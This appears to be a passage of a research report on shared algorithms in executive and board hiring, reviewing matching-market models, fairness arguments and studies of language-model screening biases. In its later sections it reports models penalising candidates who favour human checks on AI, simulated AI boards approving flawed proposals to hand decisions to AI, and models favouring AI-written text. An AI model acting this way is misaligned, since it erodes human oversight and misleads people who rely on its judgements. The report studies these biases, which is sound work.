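Most markets lie between the extremes of monoculture and polyculture. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) studies these cases, including those where institutions agree more about one group of people than about another. As agreement about any group rises, more people in every group get their first choice. But members of the group that institutions agree about more also become more likely to end up with nothing, even if each institution treats all groups alike.

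Suppose two boards each make offers to 20% of the outsiders in a database and 20% of the people their directors know. Both boards use the same screener on the outsiders, so they pick the same ones, and 20% of outsiders get an offer. The boards judge acquaintances independently, so 36% of acquaintances get at least one offer. An audit of either board alone would find equal offer rates for the two groups.

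A candidate does best with independent chances when everyone else depends on a shared score, because the shared score also lowers the cutoff for selection. Boards would create roughly this situation if they used AI to assess strangers and personal knowledge to assess everyone else. Castera and colleagues prove their results for two institutions, and for more when the institutions are alike, but rely on simulations in other cases.

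### When every firm pursues the same people

In the models so far, a firm that loses its first choice moves on freely to the next person. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, firms choose whom to interview simultaneously, can interview only a limited number of people, and get no second round. Every firm sees the same score for each applicant, which is the person's chance of passing an interview.

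Suppose two firms can each interview 20 people from the same pool of 100 applicants, whose chances of passing an interview are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both firms interview the top 20, about 18 people will pass, and the firms will hire those 18 between them. If they divide the top 40 instead, they will hire about 32. The waste gets worse with more firms and fewer interviews. Ten firms with one interview each would all call the same person, and nine would hire nobody. The fixed-posts argument fails in these cases, at least for a while, because some posts stay empty.

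Firms that took their rivals into account would spread out their interviews. A firm might interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but skip the second tenth, where it expected more competition. Baek and colleagues show that this self-interest works almost as well as central planning. In all their numerical tests, a planner who controlled every firm would have increased hires by less than 15%.

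But to spread out, a firm has to know how many others are pursuing each candidate, and it can hardly learn that from its own records. A firm that succeeds with 10% of the people it interviews from one group and 15% from another would need 254 interviews from each group to have a 95% chance of telling which rate is higher, and no board hires chief executives often enough for that. Baek and colleagues suggest that the company running the shared platform tell firms how much competition there is for each person. In executive search, a consultant who handles several searches at once presumably knows some of this already.

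AI agents may be worse than people at choosing differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested language models in games where players sometimes earn more by doing so. According to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of AI agents in freight markets, the models' choices stayed just as similar even when they could earn more by differing, whereas people varied theirs. In the freight study's own market, the agents agreed extremely closely at first, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules rather than on the models.

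Baek and colleagues say their model may not suit top executive jobs, because it treats everyone who passes the interview as equally valuable. Boards can also return to the longlist when a favourite turns them down, so crowding is more likely to delay a chief executive's appointment than to cause a lasting vacancy.

### One job or several seats

The market for chief executives is fairly close to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Vacancies open one after another, and a person who takes one job is no longer available for the next. If ten companies share a ranking, each has to look further down the list than the company that hired before it. Sharing the ranking may slightly lower the quality of the ten hires, or raise it if the ranking is much better than the boards' own judgement.

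Board seats are different because one person can hold several. Hedden and Raghavan limit their defence of monoculture mainly to exclusive opportunities, where each person can take only one, and contrast these with film awards. Every awards show can name the same best actor, so if all the juries used one ranking, fewer actors would win an award.

Suppose ten boards have one vacancy each and nobody may take more than three of the seats. All ten boards follow the same ranking, and everyone accepts every seat they are offered. The top three people take three seats each and the fourth takes the last one, so four people fill all ten vacancies. If each board had its own ranking, with a different person at the top of each, ten people would fill them.

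| Ten vacancies (illustration) | One shared ranking | Ten different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 10 people | 10 people |
| Directors, at most two seats each | 5 people | up to 10 people |
| Directors, at most three seats each | 4 people | up to 10 people |
| Directors, no limit | 1 person | up to 10 people |

The four directors would also link the boards. Each of the three people with three seats connects three pairs of boards, for a total of nine links, while ten separate directors would create none.

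A second model would not necessarily bring in more people. If five of the ten boards switched to a model that ranked entirely different people at the top, one person would take three seats and another would take two in each group of five, so four people would still hold all ten seats. The total would be four however the boards were split between the two models. To seat more than four people, the boards would need either more variety than two models provide or a lower limit on seats per person.

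Boards also have less reason than companies hiring a chief executive to avoid one another's favourites. A company that follows the same ranking as its rivals may lose its first choice to one of them, so it has a reason to look elsewhere. A board loses little when its new director joins a second board, and may even take the other appointment as a sign of quality. The incentive to look elsewhere, which limits the damage in the models of Baek and colleagues and of Kleinberg and colleagues, would therefore be weaker for boards, at least until a director reaches the cap. If the top-ranked candidate turned out to be a poor director, three boards would have appointed that person.

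The illustration exaggerates the likely effect, because each board gives a screener its own criteria, candidates turn down seats they don't have time for, and large American companies have become wary of directors who hold many seats.

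## Whether shutting out the same people is unfair or wasteful

A shared ranking mostly changes who gets a post rather than how many people do, so it is not obvious that anyone has grounds to complain. Critics of monoculture argue that it wrongs the people it shuts out. Hedden and Raghavan reject that charge. They give more weight to the objections that a shared algorithm loses information that independent judges have, and that it may never reveal how good unfamiliar candidates are. Nearly all of this debate concerns ordinary jobs and loans. People who miss out on leadership posts are seldom destitute, but the choice of leader affects everyone else too.

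### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, build the case against shared algorithms in four steps:

1. A single employer that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not wrong that person.
2. If many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms that learned from the same data, one arbitrary reason can count against a person nearly everywhere.
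3. Losing access to most of an important field harms a person enough to require a justification.
4. An arbitrary algorithm has no such justification. An accurate one has some, but perhaps not enough when the harm is great.

Much of the paper defends the first step, which sounds wrong. Creel and Hellman call a method arbitrary when it serves the employer's own aims badly. Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. An applicant who complains about this is in effect telling the employer to pursue its own interests more efficiently, and employers have no duty to applicants to do that. Discrimination by race or sex does wrong people, but not because it is arbitrary.

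Algorithms can learn chance patterns in their training data. If the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be poor employees, a model might mark down everyone who went there. This would do little damage if only one employer used the model, but if a whole industry did, Williams graduates would be shut out of a career in it. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not help, since its rivals may well use the same data.

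Creel and Hellman argue only briefly for the third step, pointing out that many moral theories would object to such exclusion, including theories about people's capabilities, their autonomy, the position of the worst off and social hierarchy. How serious the exclusion is depends on how much of the field the algorithm covers and how much the opportunity matters.

The question also remains when the models are accurate. If ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, one model might pick nine of them and miss Juan, while another, equally accurate, misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, none of them picks Juan, even though they would lose nothing by sometimes using the second. Creel and Hellman recommend that employers choose between such models at random.

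The third step is the weakest when applied to leadership. Someone no board will appoint as chief executive probably already has a good job. Bommasani and colleagues list the harms of long unemployment, such as exhausted savings, worse health and giving up on work altogether, but few of these apply to a finance chief who is passed over for the top job.

The first step also changes in the critics' favour. Creel and Hellman allow that an employer who announces its criteria may owe it to applicants to follow them, though they are unsure how far this goes. Public posts often come with a legal promise of selection on merit. A candidate who misses out on such a post because of a quirk in a model may therefore have a fair complaint, even if it happens only once.

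### Shared algorithms as bottlenecks

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) looks at the routes open to people rather than at single decisions. It borrows the term *bottleneck* from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, meaning a narrow place that people have to pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. Severity does not depend on whether the bottleneck is justified, and the paper argues that a severe one calls for action even when the justification is good.

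The main illustration, which goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a society that gives all its wealth and status to warriors and selects them by a contest at age 16. Warriors' children win more often because they are better fed and trained. Even if the society trained every child equally from birth, a child with a gift for writing would still have no way to succeed. The contest would also miss talented warriors whose skills it does not measure.

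Jain and colleagues propose a remedy, *algorithmic pluralism*, that does not strictly require many algorithms. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year, and they accept that this society offers enough opportunity. They value different algorithms, criteria and decision-makers only as ways of giving many kinds of people several chances. They therefore object to people having only one route to success, and a shared algorithm is one common cause of that.

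A shared screener for top posts is not a severe bottleneck for candidates, because they have plenty of other worthwhile careers. Top posts would also stay scarce however many algorithms there were. But in the warrior example, if the contest fails to measure strategy, the army gets poor strategists and the whole society suffers, even if the rejected candidates do well elsewhere. A screener for ministers or generals could harm the public in the same way by overlooking abilities those posts require.

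### Whether exclusion grows or moves to other people

Kathleen Creel has since developed the unfairness argument in an unpublished manuscript described by Hedden and Raghavan. It draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the arrangement, provided some cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of shifting it onto others. Creel also writes, in the abstract for a talk at MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), that human mistakes usually vary, while a model may wrongly reject the same person repeatedly. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel does not think the harm reduces to discrimination.

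Hedden and Raghavan reply that, with a fixed number of jobs, the alternative does only shift the exclusion. In their example of three candidates and two firms, each candidate goes without a job one time in three under either system. But when the firms rank separately, 12 combinations of rankings leave a given candidate without a job, and both firms put that candidate last in only four of them. In another two, the candidate comes second on both lists and loses because the firms have different first choices.

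This reply is about who gets jobs, whereas Creel is concerned with who gets considered. Creel thinks a candidate has a real chance only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a person will look at the application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They grant that reaching a human reviewer can bring confidence or interview practice, and that some people might value it for its own sake. But they think human review is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially someone who never learns that it happened.

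The critics have a good answer, which is that a person can interview for many jobs but can usually take only one. If ten boards each interview five people, they can all interview the same five, or they can interview 50 different people. In this respect interviews resemble film awards, which Hedden and Raghavan treat as an exception. A shared screener can therefore reduce the number of people who get interviewed, even when the number of appointments stays the same.

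An interview is probably worth more to a candidate in executive search than in ordinary hiring, because a good runner-up stays in the search firm's notes and so has a better chance in the next search. Someone a consultant considers and drops without a phone call gains much less.

A person who reads a candidate's file can also change who gets the post by noticing something the model missed. Hedden and Raghavan mostly set this possibility aside by analysing fully automated hiring. They reason that if the most extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. But full automation removes the human reader, so their analysis can't show what is lost when fewer candidates reach a human reader.

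### Fair chances and repeated rejection

Another version of the complaint concerns people's chances rather than the results. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a smaller chance rather than none. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on this view to argue for an element of chance in such decisions.

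Hedden and Raghavan answer that job candidates differ in merit, so perhaps the best should get the job. Even if Broome is right, a system that leaves nothing to chance can come closer to fair odds than a random one. If the fair odds are 90% for one candidate and 10% for the other, appointing the first outright is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

The argument for giving each candidate a chance is stronger for a longlist of 15 experienced executives, who may be too close in merit for anyone to rank reliably. But employees and citizens have a claim to good leadership, and it may well outweigh any candidate's claim to the job. A lottery among candidates whom nobody can tell apart would do employees and citizens little harm, but including clearly weaker candidates could harm them a lot.

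Exclusion might also build up over the years if a shared algorithm kept ranking the same people last. Hedden and Raghavan think a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They add that separate rankings can exclude the same person just as persistently. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again. Under a shared ranking, the same reversal would have given a job to the candidate rejected the year before.

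That reply works less well for leaders, because holding a top job changes an executive's record more than anything else. Boards favour people who have held one, so someone who misses out this year will look no more qualified next year, while the person who got the post will. Human boards already create this cycle, but when they judge separately, one board with unusual tastes can give someone a first appointment, and the others may then see that person differently. If all the boards follow one ranking, none of them will make that unusual choice.

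### Bias against whole groups

The complaint would be more serious if everyone who missed out belonged to the same group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Under a shared ranking, a group of ten gets no jobs only if the algorithm puts all its members in the bottom ten places. Hedden and Raghavan point out that 90 separate algorithms could shut the group out without all ranking it that low, because someone who comes second on every list gets nothing if each list has a different person at the top.

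Which system is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on what the algorithms are like:

| What the available algorithms are like | More likely to exclude a whole group |
|---|---|
| Rankings are effectively random | Neither |
| Each puts all members of some group at the bottom | Shared algorithm |
| None puts a whole group at the bottom | Separate algorithms |

Hedden and Raghavan do not think any of these cases is obviously the most realistic. There is at least some evidence that language models share preferences, since post-training disadvantaged older candidates in most of the model families that Bone and colleagues tested. When models share a preference, having institutions use different models does little for the people that preference disadvantages.

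Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm may also be easier to check. Its ranking leads directly to the outcome, whereas outcomes under many algorithms also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. The US Army could fix its algorithm's treatment of intelligence officers for everyone at once. But someone has to look in the right place to find the problem. Pymetrics passed a test that pooled all its clients' positions, although many individual positions failed. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues give the example of software that rejects people with gaps in their employment. A single firm might not find this worrying, and it could not see that all its competitors were rejecting the same people.

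One of the best arguments for using a shared screener to choose leaders is that outsiders could test it for unfairness. Anyone with access to a model can make it repeat a decision a thousand times with one detail of a candidate's career changed, which nobody can ask a board to do. But most of the large search firms have not said which models they use to find or compare candidates, so outsiders cannot yet run this test on those models.

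### Effort and gaming

People also want some control over their prospects. In the strictest form of monoculture, a platform scores each person once and sends the score to every employer, so an applicant who does badly has no chance to practise and do better elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an algorithm can reward things people can change, such as education. They also note that some of the control people have under polyculture favours the rich, who can afford more applications.

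A shared algorithm might equally give people too much control, because it would be worth gaming. Hedden and Raghavan cite a model in which gaming works best against a single evaluation. In that model, a trick raises one score a lot and doesn't change the others, while real improvement raises every score a little. But with many employers, a candidate can still pick one and learn to game its evaluation.

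Hedden and Raghavan's example from college admissions shows how an advantage can shift from some people to others. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT, an American entrance test, and the other half accept only the ACT, another such test. A student with time to prepare for both can apply to every college. If every college then accepts either test, preparing for both no longer gives that student an advantage, and a student who can prepare for only one can apply to twice as many colleges as before. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that arguments about control do not clearly favour either system.

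Gaming is probably the larger worry for senior posts. Executives often don't know that a search has passed them over, so they can learn little from rejection under any system. But they can pay advisers to rewrite their profiles, and if most search firms used one model, the advisers would soon work out which profiles it ranked highly. Interviews and references might expose someone who had exaggerated, but by then a more modest candidate would already have been screened out.

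### What an ensemble could recover

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection from the *wisdom of crowds* more seriously. Several judges who make independent mistakes know more together than any one of them, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. The losses in the models by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Peng and Garg come from losing this benefit. Hedden and Raghavan agree that many independent algorithms will choose better people than one algorithm of the same quality.

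They suggest that the answer may be a better monoculture, in which every firm uses the same *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several models, for instance by averaging them. To test this, they simulated a market of 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true ability had a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each estimate of a candidate had a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms either shared one estimate, used separate estimates or shared the average of all the separate ones. The shared average led to the best hires, with separate estimates close behind and the single shared estimate further back. This held for every number of firms they tried, whether the firms hired in turn or all at once.

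The average does better because every decision uses all the firms' estimates. If 25 firms judge separately, each sees only its own estimate of a candidate. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1.

Language models would not do nearly as well, because their errors are correlated. At the correlation of about 0.65 that Kim and colleagues measured, averaging 25 models would cut the typical error only from 0.5 to about 0.41, and adding more would hardly help. The real benefit may be somewhat greater, since mistakes in the human scores account for part of that correlation, but five chatbots are still a poor substitute for five people who know different things about a candidate.

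Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a full ensemble is practical even in ordinary hiring. Reproducing the judgement of many hiring managers would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Separate algorithms may also rely on different information, such as a personality test or social media posts, and a central developer may not find it worth collecting it all. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm that searches beyond the shared algorithm's picks can hire good people its rivals miss. The bound that Kleinberg and colleagues proved supports this, but only where firms can choose their own source of advice.

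Cost matters less in a search for a chief executive, because a company that spends months on one can afford to have several models and several people assess 15 candidates. Privacy is the bigger obstacle. The most useful information is often what a director remembers from working with someone, or what a former boss will say only in confidence, and boards that compete for the same people have little reason to share such information. Boards also want somewhat different things, so averaging their scores could favour a candidate who is acceptable to every board but not ideal for any of them.

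### Kinds of leader that nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan think the lack of exploration is perhaps the most compelling objection, although earlier critics had barely developed it. Suppose the first few recruiters who see someone's profile on a hiring platform happen to scroll past it. The platform may then treat the person as a weak candidate and stop showing the profile, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

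Computer scientists study this problem with the *multi-armed bandit*, a model named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and learns about each one only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may give up on the one with the best odds after a run of bad luck and never go back to it.

Hedden and Raghavan compare gamblers who all see one shared record with gamblers in separate groups who see only their own group's results. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse of two machines. The chance that everyone does so is 20% with one shared record, but 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) with three independent groups. In the other 99.2% of cases, at least one of the three groups keeps playing the better machine, and anyone who compares the records will eventually see that it is better. In their model, the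 groups start from the same few results, which can mislead all of them at once, so the advantage of separate groups may be smaller. Hedden and Raghavan still prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is less likely to reveal which machine is best.

The benefit depends on somebody comparing the records, because a group that has settled on the worse machine will otherwise stay there.

Hiring differs from slot machines because firms cannot all employ the same person, so a shared ranking forces most of them to try someone ranked lower. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms that started with separate information still made better hires than firms that shared information of the same quality, and produced a better record of who the best candidates were. Firms using an ensemble that pooled the separate information made the best hires and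 produced about as good a record. The simulation assumes that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform.

Real systems can also explore on purpose. Many online platforms already show some results they expect to be worse, to learn about them. A hiring algorithm can similarly give extra credit to candidates whose predicted performance is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite research by Li, Raymond and Bergman in which such an algorithm chose a more diverse set of candidates from one large company's hiring data. Even without deliberate exploration, a few users who ignore the recommendations or enjoy taking risks may produce enough information for everyone.

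The worry is more serious for leadership, where there are far fewer trials. A company that replaced its chief executive every five years would need a thousand years to complete 200 rounds. Boards that fill different posts with different people have to try new individuals, but not necessarily new kinds of people. If 300 former chief executives are available for ten posts, ten boards can work down a shared list without reaching a scientist or a trade union leader. Any model later trained on those appointments will have no evidence about how such people would have done.

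Exploration is also risky at this level. An odd search result wastes a moment of a recruiter's time, but a bad chief executive can ruin a company, and a bad minister can harm people who had no say in the appointment. Other institutions gain most of the knowledge, so each has a reason to let someone else take the risk. Boards that choose independently do sometimes run such experiments unintentionally, for instance when a director vouches for an old colleague with an unusual background.

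A single trial of a new kind of leader can easily mislead. If the first scientist to run a large bank took over just before a financial crisis, the bank's losses would be weak evidence about how well scientists run banks. One board might still conclude that scientists run banks badly, while another, which knew the person, might not. If a shared model made that mistake, it could rate scientists lower at every bank that used it.

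## What language models favour in candidates for leadership

A shared model can mark people down for something that has no bearing on how well they would do the job, which this report calls a *non-merit preference*. Researchers have found several in language models. For example, models tend to rank candidates lower if those candidates say that people should check AI's work. Models also favour text that a language model wrote. Findings on gender and race are inconsistent, and most of the tests involved ordinary jobs rather than leadership roles.

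### Candidates who want people to check AI

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether a candidate's attitude to AI changes how a model judges a résumé. They began with 566 real résumés from 24 fields, including cooking and fitness, none of which mentioned AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the personal introduction in each résumé in four ways without changing the facts:

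- The *trusting* version expresses strong confidence in AI and calls for more automation.
- The *neutral* version treats AI as a practical tool, with no praise or doubt.
- The *sceptical* version shows knowledge of AI but stresses verification and keeping decisions in human hands.
- The *no-mention* version talks about communication and reliability, and leaves AI out.

Seven models then chose between two versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders. The score is the percentage of comparisons the first version won minus the percentage it lost. Without ties, a score of 79 means the model chose the first version about nine times out of ten.

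| Model | Neutral over sceptical | No mention over sceptical | Trusting over neutral | Neutral over sceptical, different candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 58 | −34 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72 | 62 | −2 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72 | 21 | 16 | 6 |

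All seven models ranked the sceptical version below each of the other three. Expressing open trust in AI helped much less reliably. GPT-4o clearly preferred the trusting version to the neutral one, while Gemini 3 Flash had almost the opposite preference. Simply mentioning AI as a useful tool helped with every model, by 9 to 81 points over not mentioning it. GPT-4o showed this effect even for chefs and fitness workers, who hardly need AI skills.

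The models often justified these choices by calling the less sceptical candidate more "efficient" or "strategic". This preference may be partly reasonable, since a company might want a chief executive who is comfortable with new technology. But the sceptical candidates knew about AI too, and checking other people's work is a large part of a director's job. Mao and colleagues did not ask human recruiters to judge the same pairs, so it is unclear whether recruiters share the preference.

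The last column shows the results when the two résumés belonged to different people in the same field. Mao and colleagues gave one person the sceptical introduction and the other the neutral one, then swapped them. If the same person won both times, they counted the result as a tie because attitude had made no difference. Most scores fell to between 3 and 6, so on balance attitude decided roughly one comparison in 20. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, was the exception.

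Real differences in qualifications therefore outweighed attitude in most comparisons. They would probably outweigh it less often on a longlist of experienced executives, who are closer in merit. A search for a chief executive probably falls somewhere between the two designs, but these numbers don't show where.

### What simulated boards approved

Mao and colleagues also simulated what might happen if everyone on a board had the same attitude to AI. GPT-4o played all five directors on each board, with instructions that gave them the same attitude. It also wrote the proposals, checked them and prepared a briefing that every board received. Each board decided by majority vote.

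The boards considered each of 77 proposals twice, once labelled as written by a person and once labelled as written by AI. Just under half of the proposals had a fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as figures that did not add up or a breach of regulations. Some proposals would have handed executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest were ordinary changes to operations.

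| Attitude of all five simulated directors | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed proposals to hand decisions to AI approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% |

The sceptical board approved nearly all the sound proposals, so it was not simply more negative. In 74 votes each on flawed proposals, the trusting board approved 64 times and the sceptical board 11 times. Labelling a proposal as AI-written had the largest effect on the sceptical board, which already rejected most flawed proposals. The label lowered that board's approval by about nine points, compared with one to three points on the neutral and no-mention boards, and had no effect on the trusting board.

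The models that screened résumés favoured neutral users of AI more consistently than they favoured enthusiasts, so the neutral board may be more relevant than the trusting one. The neutral board still approved more than three-quarters of the flawed proposals.

This result shows a possible path from biased screening to bad decisions, but it is not evidence of how human directors behave. The sceptical directors had instructions to favour manual verification and, as expected, caught more mistakes. A real board would also have a mix of attitudes, and a single sceptic might point out the flaw to the other four.

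The two halves of the study are also separate, because Mao and colleagues assigned each board its attitudes rather than filling the seats with candidates the models had picked. When the competing candidates were different people, attitude changed so few results that one round of screening would be unlikely to produce five directors who all thought alike.

### An attempt to remove attitude from the score

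Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called *Merit-Attitude Factorization*. The model scores each candidate's skills, impact and professionalism separately, and records attitude to AI in a fourth field that does not count. The candidate with the highest average of the first three scores wins. The researchers compare this with simply telling the model to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it is evidence of relevant ability.

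| GPT-4o's preference | Ordinary prompt | Separate scores | Instruction to ignore attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting over no mention | 81 | 14 | 4 |
| Neutral over no mention | 81 | 50 | 74 |
| Trusting over neutral | 37 | −11 | −42 |
| Trusting over sceptical | 81 | 54 | 59 |
| Neutral over sceptical | 79 | 78 | 92 |
| No mention over sceptical | 13 | 63 | 82 |

Separate scores removed most of the reward for enthusiasm about AI but barely helped sceptics relative to neutral candidates. Sceptics did far worse than before against candidates who never mentioned AI, and the simple instruction widened that gap even more. Telling GPT-4o to act as an expert human recruiter changed little. On Gemini 3 Flash, separate scores also raised the penalty for sceptics, relative to the version that didn't mention AI, from 58 to 80.

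Mao and colleagues suggest that a sentence about human oversight may express an attitude and show a useful skill, so the method could discard both. Whatever the cause, a search firm that tested the remedy only on AI enthusiasts would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

### AI as the default answer

The leaning towards AI also appears outside résumé screening. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to list their top five investments, fields of study, careers or business ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. Nobody knows how often AI should appear, so these results alone do not show a bias.

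Their salary test gives better evidence. The models estimated pay for real American jobs from the job title, location, industry and a few other details. Changing only the title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimate by about 10%. In the official records for the same pairs of jobs, pay was less than 3% higher for the AI jobs. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for similar jobs outside AI.

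Trabelsi and colleagues did not ask the models to choose between candidates, but a model that overvalues an AI title when it estimates pay might also overvalue one in an executive's career history. A model could also favour candidates with AI experience earlier, by adding that experience to the requirements when it drafts a role description.

Models also favour using AI in hiring. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from American, Chinese and European developers to agree or disagree with opposing statements in 12 languages. All ten leaned towards agreeing that AI-assisted hiring identifies top candidates better than human-only hiring. That may be true for some jobs, but a board that asks a chatbot whether to screen candidates with AI is likely to get a favourable answer.

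### Text that a model wrote

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether models prefer things that a model has described. They had five models write alternatives to human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

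When choosing between items described by a human and by GPT-4, models chose the one with GPT-4's description 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People who did not know which description was which chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. Some of the models' preference for AI-written abstracts may therefore reflect quality, since people usually preferred them too, but quality does not easily explain the gap on products. The human figures are rough, because only 13 people took part. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film descriptions, people and models chose the AI version about equally often.

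In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common to test whether models favour their own writing. Models rewrote only the opening summary, using the facts in the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the one it judged stronger.

After adjusting for measures of writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The models chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the human-written version was better.

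Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting by giving models ten résumés and asking for four finalists. There were two résumés for each of five people, one with a human-written summary and one with an AI-written summary, so the two kinds should have done equally well. Across 24 occupations, résumés with a summary by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with a human-written one. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

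Two simple changes reduced the preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, and from 79 to 30 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the gaps to 30 and 23 points, respectively. But both summaries in each pair described the same person, so this test could not show how well the three models together could tell strong candidates from weak ones.

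### Does a model prefer its own writing?

The evidence mostly suggests that language models favour AI writing in general, with a smaller and less consistent preference for their own text. If so, almost any good chatbot would help a candidate with almost any screener, and candidates would have less need to guess which model an employer uses.

Xu and colleagues found the largest effects when they compared a model's text with a person's, but that comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The results varied when they compared models with one another. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When they used human judgements of quality as the benchmark, none of the three models they tested showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model.

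Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues and reached a similar conclusion. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. After adjusting for each writer's general appeal across the models, Żatuchin found that a model chose its own text only about two percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The data can rule out an extra preference much above four points, but not a smaller one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says the question bears on its business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

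Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on job applications, using newer models, in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They matched 50 real CVs to each of ten real job adverts, including ones for a chief financial officer and a sales director. Eleven models wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

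The nine screeners tended to favour the same writers. Letters by two small models that can be run free on a laptop did worst. When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. This fell to 0.12 points when they also saw the CV. By comparison, the average gap between stronger and weaker candidates on their CVs alone was 2.25 points. With the CV included, the strongest preference any screener showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

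These small differences still changed some shortlists. In the worst arrangement, the 25 stronger candidates all used the least popular writer and the 25 weaker ones all used one of the most popular. This pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top half. About two more would have dropped out even if everyone had used the same writer, because adding any letter reshuffles candidates with similar scores. With some combinations of screener and writers, the loss caused by the difference in writers rose to about 3.2 candidates.

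Most of the difference between writers came from measurable features. Letters close in meaning to the job advert gained the most, followed by letters that were easy to read. A candidate could therefore gain much of the advantage by copying the style, without using a particular model.

### How candidates might adapt

The easiest way for candidates to adapt is to run all their application materials through a leading chatbot. Using the same model as the screener might help a little more, but candidates often cannot find out which model that is. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that six open models made unstable decisions when a résumé's presentation changed but its evidence of competence did not. Even a candidate with no need to exaggerate therefore has a reason to try several versions of a résumé.

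Once everybody uses AI to write applications, the advantage mostly disappears and the applications reveal less about the candidates. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on the site Freelancer.com, which found that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often when AI had made good applications easy to write. Laurito and colleagues describe the cost of access to leading models as a "gate tax" on people who want to avoid discrimination. Few candidates for chief executive would notice that cost, but it could matter to candidates for junior public posts or for the leadership of small charities.

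Executives seldom write cover letters, but other people usually write about them. If a search firm has one model summarise every candidate, they all benefit equally from AI writing. The candidates most at risk would be those whose files still contain an old biography or a consultant's hurried notes. Models also reward text that resembles the job description, so someone who has seen the description can have a model tailor a profile to it. Well-connected candidates would therefore keep an advantage over people who don't know the search exists, even if software did all the ranking.

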